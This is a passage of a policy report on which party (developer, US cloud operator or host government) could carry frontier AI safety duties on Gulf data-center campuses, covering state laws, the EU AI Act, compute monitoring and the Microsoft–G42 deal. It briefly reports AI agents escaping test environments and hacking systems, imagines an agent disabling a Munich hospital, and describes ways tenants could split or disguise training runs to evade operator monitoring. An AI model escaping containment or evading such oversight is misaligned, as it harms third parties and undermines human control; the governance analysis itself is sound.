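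None of these models meets the American or European thresholds for a frontier model. But a shortage of chips will soon no longer be a good reason to expect this to continue, because the host-state tenant on the example campus could repeat all of Falcon 180B's training in two days.

CSIS cites Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Around fifteen others fell between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concludes that the state laws would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That is almost certainly too few developers, because outsiders can count only the models whose training compute they can estimate, and leading developers now publish little about their training. The list includes no Anthropic model, although CSIS says the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed the White House in April 2026.

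If outsiders can't estimate the compute used to train the best-known American models, they will find it even harder to do so for a private model in the Gulf. A host-state company could train a model past the threshold and deny it, and the denial would be hard to disprove without records from whoever runs the cluster.

### Models that nobody releases

If a developer keeps a new model inside the company, perhaps to help its engineers build the next one, the report that the American laws require at release is not due. But a large developer's framework must still cover the risks of internal use, and the developer must send officials a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. An American company that used a private model on the example campus for a year would therefore have to send California about four summaries, provided it had made such assessments.

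New York's law has a narrower scope. It wouldn't apply if the company developed the model in California and Abu Dhabi and ran it only in those places. The EU act generally doesn't cover a model that the developer keeps internal either, unless the developer uses it to provide a service in Europe.

The EU act also excludes research, testing and development on a model before its release. This exemption became controversial in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web reported that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, but that some lawyers believe the exemption puts such testing outside the law. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations as early as that month.

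Both the Commission and the companies can find support in the act. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks another organization's computers is plainly operating in the real world. But the act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Nobody intended these agents to leave the laboratory, so the companies can argue that the tests remained research. The Commission's guidelines support its case because they treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run and expect developers of the riskiest models to manage risks from then on.

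The outcome matters for a foreign campus because training and early testing would happen there. Suppose the American tenant tests an unreleased agent on the example campus, and the agent breaks out and disables a hospital's computers in Munich. Under a broad reading of the exemption, the EU act would not apply to the test, even if the company planned to sell the agent in Europe a month later. German prosecutors could still investigate under criminal law, but the developer would have had no duty under the act to prevent the accident or report it.

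The three state laws might not cover such a break-out either. They treat a loss of control or the theft of weights as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If the Munich hospital switched to paper records and no patient was harmed, the American tenant would probably not have to report anything, unless the agent had deceived the company in a way that greatly increased the danger.

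### Open weights that others retrain

Publishing a model's weights lets other people change the model, including by training away its refusals. Suppose an American developer openly releases a model trained with 10^26 operations, and the host-state tenant retrains it for two weeks on 25,000 chips. The retraining takes about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, roughly a quarter of the American threshold.

California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use" to train the model. This wording suggests that only the host-state tenant's own computing counts, which would keep the tenant below the threshold. Illinois's law omits those words, and all three laws include the original training run when measuring the computing used for a retrained model. A lawyer could therefore argue that, under Illinois's law, the first developer's 10^26 operations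 count toward the tenant's total and make it a frontier developer on its first day of retraining.

The Commission's guidelines on the EU act set a clearer rule. A company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. In this example a third would be 3.3 × 10^25 operations, which the tenant would reach after about 18 days, so a two-week run would not make it responsible as a developer.

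The American developer's responsibility for the retrained version is also unclear. The developer must report incidents involving "its frontier models", but the statutes don't specify whether that includes a copy someone else has altered. Gulf developers already build on other companies' open models, as in the case of K2 Think, so retraining could often leave a capable model with no responsible developer.

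### What federal law would add

No federal statute yet imposes comparable duties. In early June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). CSIS describes the result as a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to models before release. The order also rules out mandatory licensing before release (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). A developer could therefore decline to take part, whether it trained its model in Texas or Abu Dhabi.

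The government used a much stronger power, export controls, the same month. Mills reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. This was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. Unlike the safety laws, export controls depend heavily on location, because copying controlled weights to a computer in Abu Dhabi is an export. But the department's letter covered only two models from one company, and an export license doesn't by itself create a lasting duty to test.

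Congress has been considering broader rules. The draft Great American AI Act, also from June, would require developers to publish frameworks, obtain outside audits and protect whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also override state laws for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours.

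In July the draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the same day and lists no further action.

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would correct two of the weaknesses in the state laws. It treats any theft of frontier weights, or any loss of control over a frontier model, as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. It also counts a company as large if, over three years, the company and its affiliates earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A heavily funded start-up would therefore qualify long before it reached $500 million in annual revenue.

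The bill's definitions cover a developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" whose model people use, or can obtain, in that commerce, but they don't mention foreign data centers. In American law, foreign commerce means trade between the United States and other countries. The American tenant on the example campus clearly qualifies. The host-state tenant might too, because it buys computing from an American company, but if all its users are local, it is less clear whether its model is "used" in foreign commerce. Congress could settle this with one sentence extending the act to any frontier model trained on a cluster that an American company runs abroad.

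It would be wise to clarify whether the bill covers foreign sites before passing it. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the bill would prevent states from creating new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and catastrophic risk reporting. If the federal law turned out not to cover a foreign site, states could do little to fill the gap.

PolicyRisk also describes a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An American developer could obey such an order by stopping the training run from its headquarters, without any official entering the foreign data center.

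### How well the developer would do as duty-bearer

For testing, the developer is the only realistic choice among the parties on the campus. It knows more than anyone else about what its model can do, and it has the weights, the records of earlier tests and the staff who can interpret a strange result. It can also change the model or delay the release. The landlord can do none of this, and the cloud operator could do it only if the developer gave it far more access than usual.

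American authorities can also punish an American developer easily, because its executives, bank accounts and many of its customers are in the United States. Detecting a breach is harder, because the developer runs the tests, writes the summary and decides whether an event counts as an incident, all of which can affect its sales. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but an official who sees only the summary may have no reason to doubt it.

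Outside audits should help, but the Illinois audits will not begin until 2028 and will mainly check whether the developer follows its own rules. Whistleblowers may be more useful in the meantime. California and Illinois protect employees who report serious dangers, while New York dropped a similar clause from its bill, as CSIS notes. But even the California and Illinois laws only stop a developer from retaliating against its own safety staff. On a foreign campus, they would not protect a repair technician who works for the landlord and reports seeing a colleague leave with a drive.

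The host state would have little reason to object to most of these duties. A report about stolen weights is more sensitive, since it might describe weak points in the host's building or network, and SB 53 allows California to pass incident reports to the federal government. The developer could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance with the landlord on what a report may include about the site, but the host should not be able to veto the report.

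The accountability gaps are more serious. Today's laws can leave out the host-state tenant, although it knows its model as well as the American tenant knows its own. No foreign regulator can compel the host-state tenant to test, and its own government may also be its owner.

Even for the American tenant, the duty depends on information from other companies. The deadline for an incident report starts when the developer discovers the incident or learns enough to suspect one. If the operator notices a 2-terabyte file leaving the storage system and says nothing, the developer's deadline may never start. New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, and on a site with a separate landlord and operator, the developer can usually point to one of them.

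SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on operators of computing clusters as well as on model developers. The operators' duties would have included identifying their customers.

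## Placing the duties on the US cloud operator

To bill its customers, a cloud company has to know who they are and how much computing they use. A legal duty based on that knowledge is attractive on a foreign campus because one American company may run the machines for every tenant, including the host-state tenant that the safety laws can leave out. The operator can tell that a tenant is training a very large model without opening any of its files, but it can't tell whether the model is dangerous.

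### What an operator can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses interviews with six providers and the privacy policies of companies such as Amazon and Google to examine what operators already know about their customers. The table below follows the paper's classification.

| Records | What they show | Can a tenant falsify or disguise them? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details, such as names, bank accounts and log-in locations | Who the customer claims to be | Often |
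| Bills, with the number and type of chips and the hours of use | The most computing the tenant could have done | Hardly ever |
| Measurements of the cluster, such as power draw and traffic between machines | Whether the work looks like training or inference | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| Measurements of each machine, such as how hard its chips and memory are working | A closer count of operations | Yes, with similar losses |
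| Code and data | What the model is and what it learned from | Operators normally can't inspect these |

A large training run is fairly easy to recognize. Tens of thousands of chips work at a steady rate for weeks, exchange data with one another in regular patterns, and send little to the internet. A chatbot running on the same chips would be busier when its users are awake and would send them answers all day.

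Software can learn to spot such differences. Researchers used a public MIT dataset with records of more than 3,000 jobs to build programs that could tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. Other programs have sorted computing jobs about as well from power draw alone. This second method is useful for tenants who rent bare machines, because the operator can still measure their electricity use.

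Heim and colleagues warn that these results may not carry over to a commercial cloud. The researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, on only a few types of machine, and even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if every error leads to a false report to a regulator. This worry is reasonable for a cloud region with thousands of customers, but the example campus has only two tenants, so the operator could settle a doubtful case with a phone call. The paper suggests a procedure that is almost as simple, in which a tenant declares what it will do with a large block of chips, and the operator compares the declaration with its measurements and asks questions if they don't match.

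Newer methods make training harder to recognize. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from those that score well. Generating these attempts looks much like inference. Developers use reinforcement learning far more than they did in early 2024, so an operator that looks only for the pattern of older training methods could miss a growing share of training.

### From a bill to a training run

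An operator can estimate the size of a run from the chip-hours it bills, where a chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. At 40 percent of its peak, as assumed earlier, a B200 performs about 3.2 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 32 million chip-hours.

Newer chips would slightly shorten the two weeks the whole campus needs for such a run. The GB300, which CSET expects at Stargate UAE, peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the same precision. At 40 percent of peak, 100,000 of them would perform 10^20 operations a second, so a run of 10^26 operations would take a million seconds, or 11.6 days.

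Heim and colleagues write that a developer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34 percent of peak performance, to reach 10^26 operations. Those figures give about 1.6 × 10^26, and the same chips would reach 10^26 after 57 days. A regulator who relied on the example would expect the report a month too late.

The 40 percent is also an assumption, and it can determine whether a tenant passes the threshold. If the host-state tenant uses 36 million chip-hours, it performs 1.1 × 10^26 operations at 40 percent of peak, which is over the threshold, but only 7 × 10^25 at 25 percent. Numerical precision matters even more, since a B200 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers assumed here. Operators can get a better figure from counters inside the chips if they have access to them.

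The operator needs traffic patterns as well as billing records, because even a perfect count of operations doesn't show what the tenant used them for. The same 36 million chip-hours could have trained one frontier model or a dozen smaller ones, or run a busy chatbot.

An operator that waits for a run's total to pass 10^26 operations will report the run when it is nearly over. Heim and colleagues recommend measuring the rate of computing as well as the total. A rule could use the rate to get an earlier warning, for example by covering any tenant with enough chips to reach 10^26 operations within 90 days. That would take about 15,000 B200s, so both tenants on the example campus would be covered from the day they signed their leases.

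### What the records leave out

None of these records shows what a model can do. A specialized weather model and a general-purpose model that can help design a pathogen could produce the same bill and similar power draw. The operator also can't check whether a tenant ran a particular safety test or trained on particular data without seeing the tenant's code or files, which cloud contracts generally forbid.

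Confidential computing may eventually offer a way around this. The chip feature that hides a tenant's memory from the operator can also produce a signed statement about what the chip did. A developer could use that statement to prove that it ran a certain test and got a certain result, without revealing the model. The statement would not show whether the test was any good, however, and when Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use.

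A tenant can also avoid the threshold by splitting a run between operators. To train a model with 1.6 × 10^26 operations, the host-state tenant could use the example campus for 42 days, stop at 8 × 10^25 operations, copy the half-trained model to another operator's campus nearby, and finish there. Neither operator would see a run above 10^26 operations.

Heim and colleagues think it would be hard for a frontier developer to split a training run among operators to stay under the threshold. Each new generation of models has tended to need about ten times as much computing as the last, so a developer that wanted 10^27 operations would have to find more than ten operators to stay under 10^26 with each. This argument works for leading developers, but a latecomer aiming just past the threshold needs only two operators. On a Gulf campus, the latecomer is likely to be the host-state tenant. A trigger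 based on the rate of computing would catch it at the first campus. Operators could also compare their records, as the paper proposes, if competition law allows it and the second operator is willing.

Retraining is harder to catch. The two-week retraining of an open American model described earlier would use 8.4 million chip-hours, about a quarter of the number needed for 10^26 operations. The bill would look like that of a medium-sized project, and the operator could not tell from it that the tenant had started from a frontier model.

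### Four jobs for the operator

Heim and colleagues propose that operators secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers tell them, and enforce the rules by limiting access to computing. They intend this to supplement the regulation of developers. Their paper is mainly about companies that both own and operate data centers. On many foreign campuses, one company owns the data center and another operates it, which weakens some of the four jobs more than others.

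Security suffers most from the split. A cloud company normally provides the locks, guards and firewalls, and its customers protect their own accounts and data. According to the paper, this arrangement can stop most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not hackers backed by a government. On the example campus, however, the guards work for the landlord. A law could hold the American operator responsible for the network and the administrator accounts, but it would make little sense to punish the operator for a door the landlord's guard left open.

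The US cloud operator could meet almost all of a record-keeping duty even when it shares control of the data center with other parties. Operators already keep the necessary records for billing and maintenance, so a law would mainly have to say which ones to keep and for how long. After a theft of model weights, the network logs could show when a very large file left the storage system and where it went.

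Verification works best when the check is simple. An operator has no way to judge whether a developer's biology tests were adequate, but it can refuse to provide 50,000 chips until the developer shows that it has notified a government of the planned run. Heim and colleagues suggest this kind of check. On the example campus, it would give an American company practical leverage over the host-state tenant without anyone having to read the tenant's files.

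An operator can easily cut off a customer's account, and it can also slow a job or pause it while officials investigate. Stopping one particular model is much harder, because the operator usually can't tell which model a customer is running. Cutting off the host-state tenant is also risky for the American operator, because the tenant is a sister company of the foreign landlord that owns the chips. The landlord could respond by ending the contract and hiring someone else to administer the cluster.

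### American attempts to bind operators

The Commerce Department tried several times in 2024 and early 2025 to place duties on the companies that run large clusters.

| | Operators covered abroad | Main duty | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-identification proposal, January 2024 | US cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services, but not foreign subsidiaries | Verify foreign customers and report their large training runs | Still a proposal when the Biden administration ended |
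| Reporting proposal, September 2024 | US companies, including their foreign branches | Tell the government each quarter about large clusters and training runs | Still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order behind it |
| Data Center Validated End User program, October 2024 | Operators that apply and win approval | Accept audits and inspections, and report how the site is used | Voluntary, with apparently no Gulf members by October 2025 |
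| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Companies that want favored status for chip exports | Limit the computing power placed abroad and meet security standards | Dropped in May 2025 |

The January 2024 proposal would have covered the host-state tenant on the example campus. According to the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, its stated purpose was to stop foreign actors from using American cloud services for cyberattacks. "KYC" stands for "know your customer", the banking term for identity checks. But the proposal also had a section on large AI models. *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, from the law firm Kelley Drye, gives the example of a foreign corporation that signs an agreement to train a large model on an American provider's machines. The provider would have had to report it.

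The duty covered only foreign customers, so the operator would not have had to file a report on a neighboring American developer. The proposal also left out foreign subsidiaries of American providers, so the operator might have avoided the duty altogether by having a local subsidiary sign the contracts.

According to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI*, the proposal covered foreign companies that resell American cloud services, but not foreign companies that sell their own. Humain would therefore have had to identify its foreign customers when reselling AWS, but not when renting out its own Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department could have sought civil or criminal penalties for violations and ordered a provider to refuse or impose conditions on a customer.

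Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* describes a duty to report a training run that depended on the provider's "knowledge" of it. In export law, knowledge includes deliberate blindness as well as certainty. An operator that billed a customer for 32 million chip-hours would struggle to deny knowing the scale of the computing, but it could still argue that it thought the customer was running a chatbot rather than training a model.

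Industry executives had objected to broad identity checks before the proposal appeared. In a 2023 report cited by Heim and colleagues, the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of executives that advises the president, argued that checking every foreign customer would do little against cyberattacks, raise privacy problems and make American clouds less competitive. These are good arguments against checking everyone who rents a small web server, but they are much weaker against checking the few customers who can afford 15,000 advanced chips. Microsoft itself had discussed checks on that sort of customer in 2023. The argument about competition is harder to dismiss on a foreign campus, where a reluctant tenant might switch to an operator from another country.

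The September 2024 proposal applied to American companies themselves, whether they developed models or ran clusters. It covered any training run above 10^26 operations and any company "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a large enough cluster (Federal Register, 2024). A cluster qualified if its machines shared a network faster than 300 gigabits per second and it had a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second. The example campus has a maximum of 2.2 × 10^20, more than twice the threshold.

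Under the proposal, companies would have had to notify the department every quarter of their plans for the next six months and answer its questions within 30 days. The questions would have covered the security of the model weights and the results of any red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The proposal did not require companies to run such tests.

The burden would have been small. The department expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time.

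The text did not limit the reporting duty to clusters on American soil, and it expressly included foreign branches. A branch is legally part of the American company, but a subsidiary incorporated in Abu Dhabi is a separate company under Emirati law. It is also unclear whether an American operator "possesses" chips that a host-state company owns. The operator could say that it only administers them, and the host-state company, being foreign, would have no duty to report them either.

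The landlord could also have stayed below the size limit by dividing the example campus into three separate networks of about 33,000 chips, each with a maximum of 7.3 × 10^19 operations a second. Any one of them could still have completed a run of 10^26 operations in 40 days. An American developer would have had to report that run itself, but the host-state tenant would not.

The training reports in the January proposal and the entire September proposal rested on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. A presidential document on GovInfo, the government's document service, records the revocation. The same document lists Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, the basis for the customer identity checks, but doesn't mention that it was revoked. A future administration might therefore be able to revive the identity checks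 more easily than the training reports.

The Data Center Validated End User program is voluntary. An operator that passes the government's review can receive advanced chips without a license for each shipment, in exchange for accepting audits, inspections and reporting requirements. In principle, the program could bind a host-state operator as well as an American one, which neither of the 2024 proposals could do. But CSET found that no Gulf company appeared to have joined by October 2025, either because the conditions were too demanding or because governments preferred to negotiate special deals. CSET also doubted that officials would learn from the program how an operator allocates its computing or what models its customers train. The UAE's largest importers have even less reason to join now that they are exempt from licenses.

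The AI Diffusion Rule limited where US cloud operators could put their computing power. An American company with the rule's favored status had to keep at least half of its advanced computing power in the United States, and at least three quarters in the United States and close allies combined. It could put no more than 7 percent in any one Gulf country, so it would have needed about 1.4 million chips in total to place 100,000 of its own in the UAE. The rule also required strong security, but none of these conditions required the operator to find out whether its customers' models were dangerous. According to CSET, the rule was technically still in the regulations in October 2025, months after the Trump administration dropped it, because the Commerce Department had not published a formal repeal.

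### The agreement between Microsoft and G42

While these proposals stalled, Microsoft and G42 wrote some operator duties into a contract. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft (2024) announced that an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" would govern the companies' joint work on security, responsible AI and compliance with trade law. The companies consulted the American and Emirati governments closely while writing the agreement, but neither government is a party to it.

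Microsoft and G42 have not published the text of their agreement, but CSET has pieced together its main terms from public statements and press reports. Both companies must comply with American export law, raise their security standards and prevent the diversion of Microsoft's technology. G42 must screen its customers to exclude Chinese entities. A joint compliance committee is supposed to meet every quarter to review risks and progress. If G42 breaks its promises, it can face financial penalties, and Microsoft can take the dispute to arbitration in London.

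Arbitration is a private trial before judges whom the two sides help to choose. London is a sensible place for it, because an Emirati court would have to rule against a company that the president's brother controls. The UAE has joined the New York Convention, the treaty under which courts in most countries enforce arbitration awards, so Microsoft could ask for enforcement in Abu Dhabi or wherever else G42 has assets. The drawback is that London arbitrations are normally confidential, so the public might never learn that G42 had broken the agreement, or how.

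Microsoft is also an awkward choice of enforcer, because G42 is both its customer and its landlord. A large penalty against G42 would reduce the value of Microsoft's investment. The two governments have to rely on Microsoft to bring claims unless the unpublished text gives them a right to do so.

The contract is probably strong largely because of pressure from the US government. Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024) reports that G42 reached an understanding with the Commerce Department in 2023 that it would reduce its presence in China or face possible punitive measures. CSET classes G42's removal of Huawei equipment and sale of Chinese investments as voluntary because the contract did not require them, but they seem less than fully voluntary given that threat.

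When members of Congress questioned the announced deal in the summer of 2024, Microsoft decided to lease certain sensitive AI products to G42 instead of transferring them. In September the US government approved advanced chips for a site that Microsoft runs in the UAE, with restrictions on who could use them. Microsoft had to obey these restrictions regardless of its contract terms.

The agreement appears to cover only the Azure systems that Microsoft runs inside G42's data centers. It doesn't apply to clusters that G42 builds with another company's technology, and it may not apply even to some projects that use Microsoft's. In March 2025, the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (2025) announced a multi-year deal with Microsoft and Core42, a G42 company, for a sovereign cloud to run government services. CSET lists this among the projects that seem to fall outside the agreement.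 Stargate UAE, a much larger site, had no equivalent contract when CSET wrote.

CSET's account of the terms includes no duty to test models for dangerous abilities or to report incidents to a government. The companies could add such a duty, since they already have a committee and a system of penalties. For example, Microsoft could promise to withhold large blocks of chips until a customer shows that it has notified the authorities. But the duty would apply only to Microsoft's own systems, so G42 could avoid it by training on another cluster.

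### Weighing the operator as duty-bearer

American authorities can punish an American operator about as easily as an American developer. They can also detect some breaches by operators more easily, because computing leaves physical evidence. If an operator reports that half of its chips are idle while the campus draws nearly its full 200 megawatts, authorities have reason to doubt the report. Heim and colleagues would add spot checks and a registry of who owns advanced chips, and suggest that governments might license operators.

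But an operator has strong reasons not to investigate its customers too closely. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, the American developer would pay nearly $2 billion a year for its 75,000 chips. Even if the landlord takes most of that, few operators would want to lose such a customer over a doubtful power-meter reading. In the Gulf, the customer, the landlord and the investor may all belong to the same ruling circle. CSET warns that American companies might take positions on governance that they would otherwise avoid, to keep access to Gulf money and markets.

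The conflict is worse when the operator and the developer are the same company or close partners. Heim and colleagues point to Google, which builds data centers for its own models, and to the financial ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic. Both partners profit from faster AI development, so they have unusually strong incentives to collude on a false report. The paper's proposed remedies include outside scrutiny, whistleblower protection and, eventually, rules that keep operators sufficiently independent of their customers. Heim and colleagues would also apply the same duties to companies that supply their own computing, as OpenAI or xAI could in the UAE.

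Host governments are likely to object more strongly to operator duties than to developer duties, because an American operator would be reporting to the US government on the host's companies from inside the host's territory, while a developer reports on its own model. CSET notes that the UAE has primary jurisdiction over data centers on its soil unless it agrees otherwise. Without such an agreement, American oversight depends on contracts and export license conditions.

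The operator can then face incompatible orders. If Washington demands the host-state tenant's usage records and the host government declares them a state secret, the operator must break one country's law to obey the other's. Cloud companies have faced similar disputes. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after American investigators had trouble getting data that American companies stored abroad. European courts have twice struck down agreements for sending personal data to the United States because the agreements did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. A Gulf government could also point to 2022, when, according to Heim and colleagues, the US government used its foreign surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

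The operator could avoid much of this trouble by reporting only the customer's name, the number of chips, the hours of use and the estimated number of operations, which reveal nothing about what is in the files. Privacy laws such as the EU's mainly protect individuals and place fewer limits on data about companies. The tenant could also agree to the disclosure in its lease, before it has sensitive work to protect. And if the host-state tenant on the example campus took its encryption keys back from the operator, the operator could not give the US government readable copies of the tenant's stored files, even if ordered to. These steps wouldn't help against a host government that regards even the existence of a training run as secret, but they would weaken its complaint.

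For friendly countries, Heim and colleagues suggest that the operator could report to the customer's home government, which would then share some of the information with Washington. This might work well for a French tenant. On the example campus, however, the operator would be reporting the host-state tenant to the government that owns it, and Washington would depend on that government to pass the report on.

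The operator's big advantage is that it can close the gap the developer laws leave. On the example campus, an operator duty also covers the host-state tenant's 25,000 chips, wherever the tenant's customers are and even if the tenant denies that its model exists.

That coverage includes only clusters run by American companies, and the law itself could shrink it. Heim and colleagues warn that if one country acts alone, the customers with the most to hide will move to operators elsewhere. The host-state tenant could move across the road if the landlord ran the second campus with its own staff, and only the host government could send inspectors there without asking permission.

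## Placing the duties on the host government

A host government would be bound by a promise to another government, most likely the United States, to pass safety rules for its territory and enforce them against everyone there, including companies it owns. The rules could still require developers to run tests and operators to keep records, but the host would break its promise if it never passed them or quietly exempted a company owned by a relative of the ruler.

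The promise would cover everyone on the example campus and on the host-state company's own campus across the road. A duty on US operators would cover less. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. Among projects with reported AI uses, American companies operated 56 percent by value and other known operators 19 percent. The operators of the remaining 25 percent couldn't be identified, so a duty on US operators would have missed 19 to 44 percent of the value. The figures predate the big Gulf campuses, where the mix may differ.

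Richardson and colleagues explain that, under international law, a state may regulate both what happens on its territory and what its own citizens and companies do anywhere.

### The duty to prevent harm abroad

Customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, already requires a host government to take reasonable steps to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm in another state. Lawyers call this duty due diligence. It goes back to a case in which a tribunal held Canada responsible for damage to farms in Washington State from a Canadian smelter's sulfur fumes. In 1949 the International Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to Albania, which had failed to warn British warships about mines in its waters.

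In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission drafted articles on the reasonable steps a state should take when an activity is lawful but dangerous. The state should authorize the activity in advance, have someone assess the risk, and notify the countries that might be harmed. These duties closely resemble safety testing and incident reporting. But governments never turned the draft into a treaty, and it covers only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". That includes a chemical plant leaking into a shared river, but it may not include criminals stealing a model file in the Gulf and using it to attack a hospital in Munich.

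Governments disagree about whether the rule binds them when harm is done through computer networks. In 2015 UN members endorsed a norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful acts online, but described it as voluntary.

Even where the rule applies, it requires the host to try to prevent harm, not to succeed. If Germany blamed the host state for the attack on the hospital, it would have to show that the host knew or should have known about the danger and did too little. A host that had required tests and checked that the tenant ran them would probably have met its duty, even though the attack succeeded. A host with no rules for frontier training would be in a much worse position, so a cautious government has a reason to legislate even without American pressure.

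Germany might also have no court that could hear its case. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have consented. In May 2025 it dismissed Sudan's claim that the UAE was complicit in genocide, because the UAE had opted out of the court's jurisdiction when it joined the Genocide Convention. The due-care rule is a good reason to make an agreement about AI campuses, but it would not replace one well.

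### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal for binding governments. An International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and check whether each country has put them into law and can enforce them. The organization would certify countries and leave individual companies to national regulators.

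Member states would then refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export advanced chips to them. Aviation works similarly. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other governments supervise their airlines to international standards, and can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if its government does not.

To be certified, a country would also have to adopt these trade restrictions. International agreements often fail because punishing a violator is costly and each member hopes another will do it. Under this proposal, the restrictions would apply automatically, and members would have to organize to avoid enforcing them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the system could collapse if a few large markets left.

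They sketch a standard under which each country would license large models, the firms that train them, and data centers. Their example thresholds are 10^24 operations for a model and 1,000 chips for a data center. Both are low for a modern campus. The host-state tenant's 25,000 chips would perform 10^24 operations in about 13 hours, and 1,000 chips need only about 2 megawatts. The model threshold would also have covered Falcon 180B, which falls below the American and European thresholds for frontier models. Data centers could not rent computing power to an unlicensed firm, so the host-state tenant on the example campus would need a license before it could start.

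For countries that can't afford a regulator of this kind, the organization would monitor companies as a service and leave any punishment to the government. This service could also help a rich country with a credibility problem. Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, who headed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and compared its inspections to those of an elevator company, since a sign saying that the owner of the house had inspected the elevator would be less convincing. The comparison fits Abu Dhabi rather well, because the national security adviser also chairs G42.

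The proposal fits a foreign campus less well when it comes to trade secrets. Trager and colleagues leave inspections to domestic regulators partly to protect those secrets, since they expect the most advanced companies to be regulated by their own governments. On a Gulf campus, the domestic regulator is foreign to an American tenant. If it inspected the tenant's model thoroughly, it might learn the secrets the proposal is meant to protect.

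The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so it excludes anything built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Such exclusions are common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defense and national security out of its survey because governments often regulate them through unpublished rules, and outsiders can't tell whether such rules exist. Under the proposal, a host could exempt its most worrying model by calling it an intelligence project. An agreement about a specific campus could close this gap by covering every large training run on imported American chips, whatever its purpose, though the host would probably ask whether the same rule applied to the Pentagon's models.

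No government has set up the organization. The United States could still apply the idea on its own because it controls the chips, but its July 2026 rule exempted the UAE's main importers from licenses without requiring a safety regime in return.

### The nuclear agreement of 2009

The UAE has accepted a demanding version of this bargain before. According to NTI's *US UAE Nuclear Cooperation*, it promised in a 2008 policy paper to allow thorough inspections of its planned nuclear power program and to forgo enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, the two processes that can yield material for a bomb. The US and the UAE signed a cooperation agreement in January 2009, then renegotiated it to make the pledge legally binding and signed again in May.

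Article 7 of the final *Agreement for Cooperation* (U.S. Congress, 2009) forbids the UAE to enrich or reprocess nuclear material on its territory. No partner had previously accepted such a ban in a US nuclear cooperation agreement. A witness in *Senate Hearing 111-331* (U.S. Senate) stressed that the ban was "not merely a pledge". In return, the UAE could buy American reactors and fuel for 30 years, and the United States promised to try to keep the fuel supply reliable.

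The IAEA does the inspections, and before the United States would license any exports, the UAE had to bring into force an additional protocol that gives the agency wider access. If the agency stopped inspecting, the United States could send its own inspectors. The UAE could not unreasonably withhold approval of them, though its officials could accompany them. The inspectors could enter every place and see all the data they needed to account for the nuclear material.

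If the UAE seriously violated the agreement, the United States could stop cooperating and demand the return of everything it had supplied, along with any bomb-usable material made with it. The United States would have to pay fair market value for what it took back. If the violation was accidental, it would also have to try to give the UAE time to correct it. The agreement sends disputes to negotiation or another peaceful method both sides accept, so neither government can take the other to court under it.

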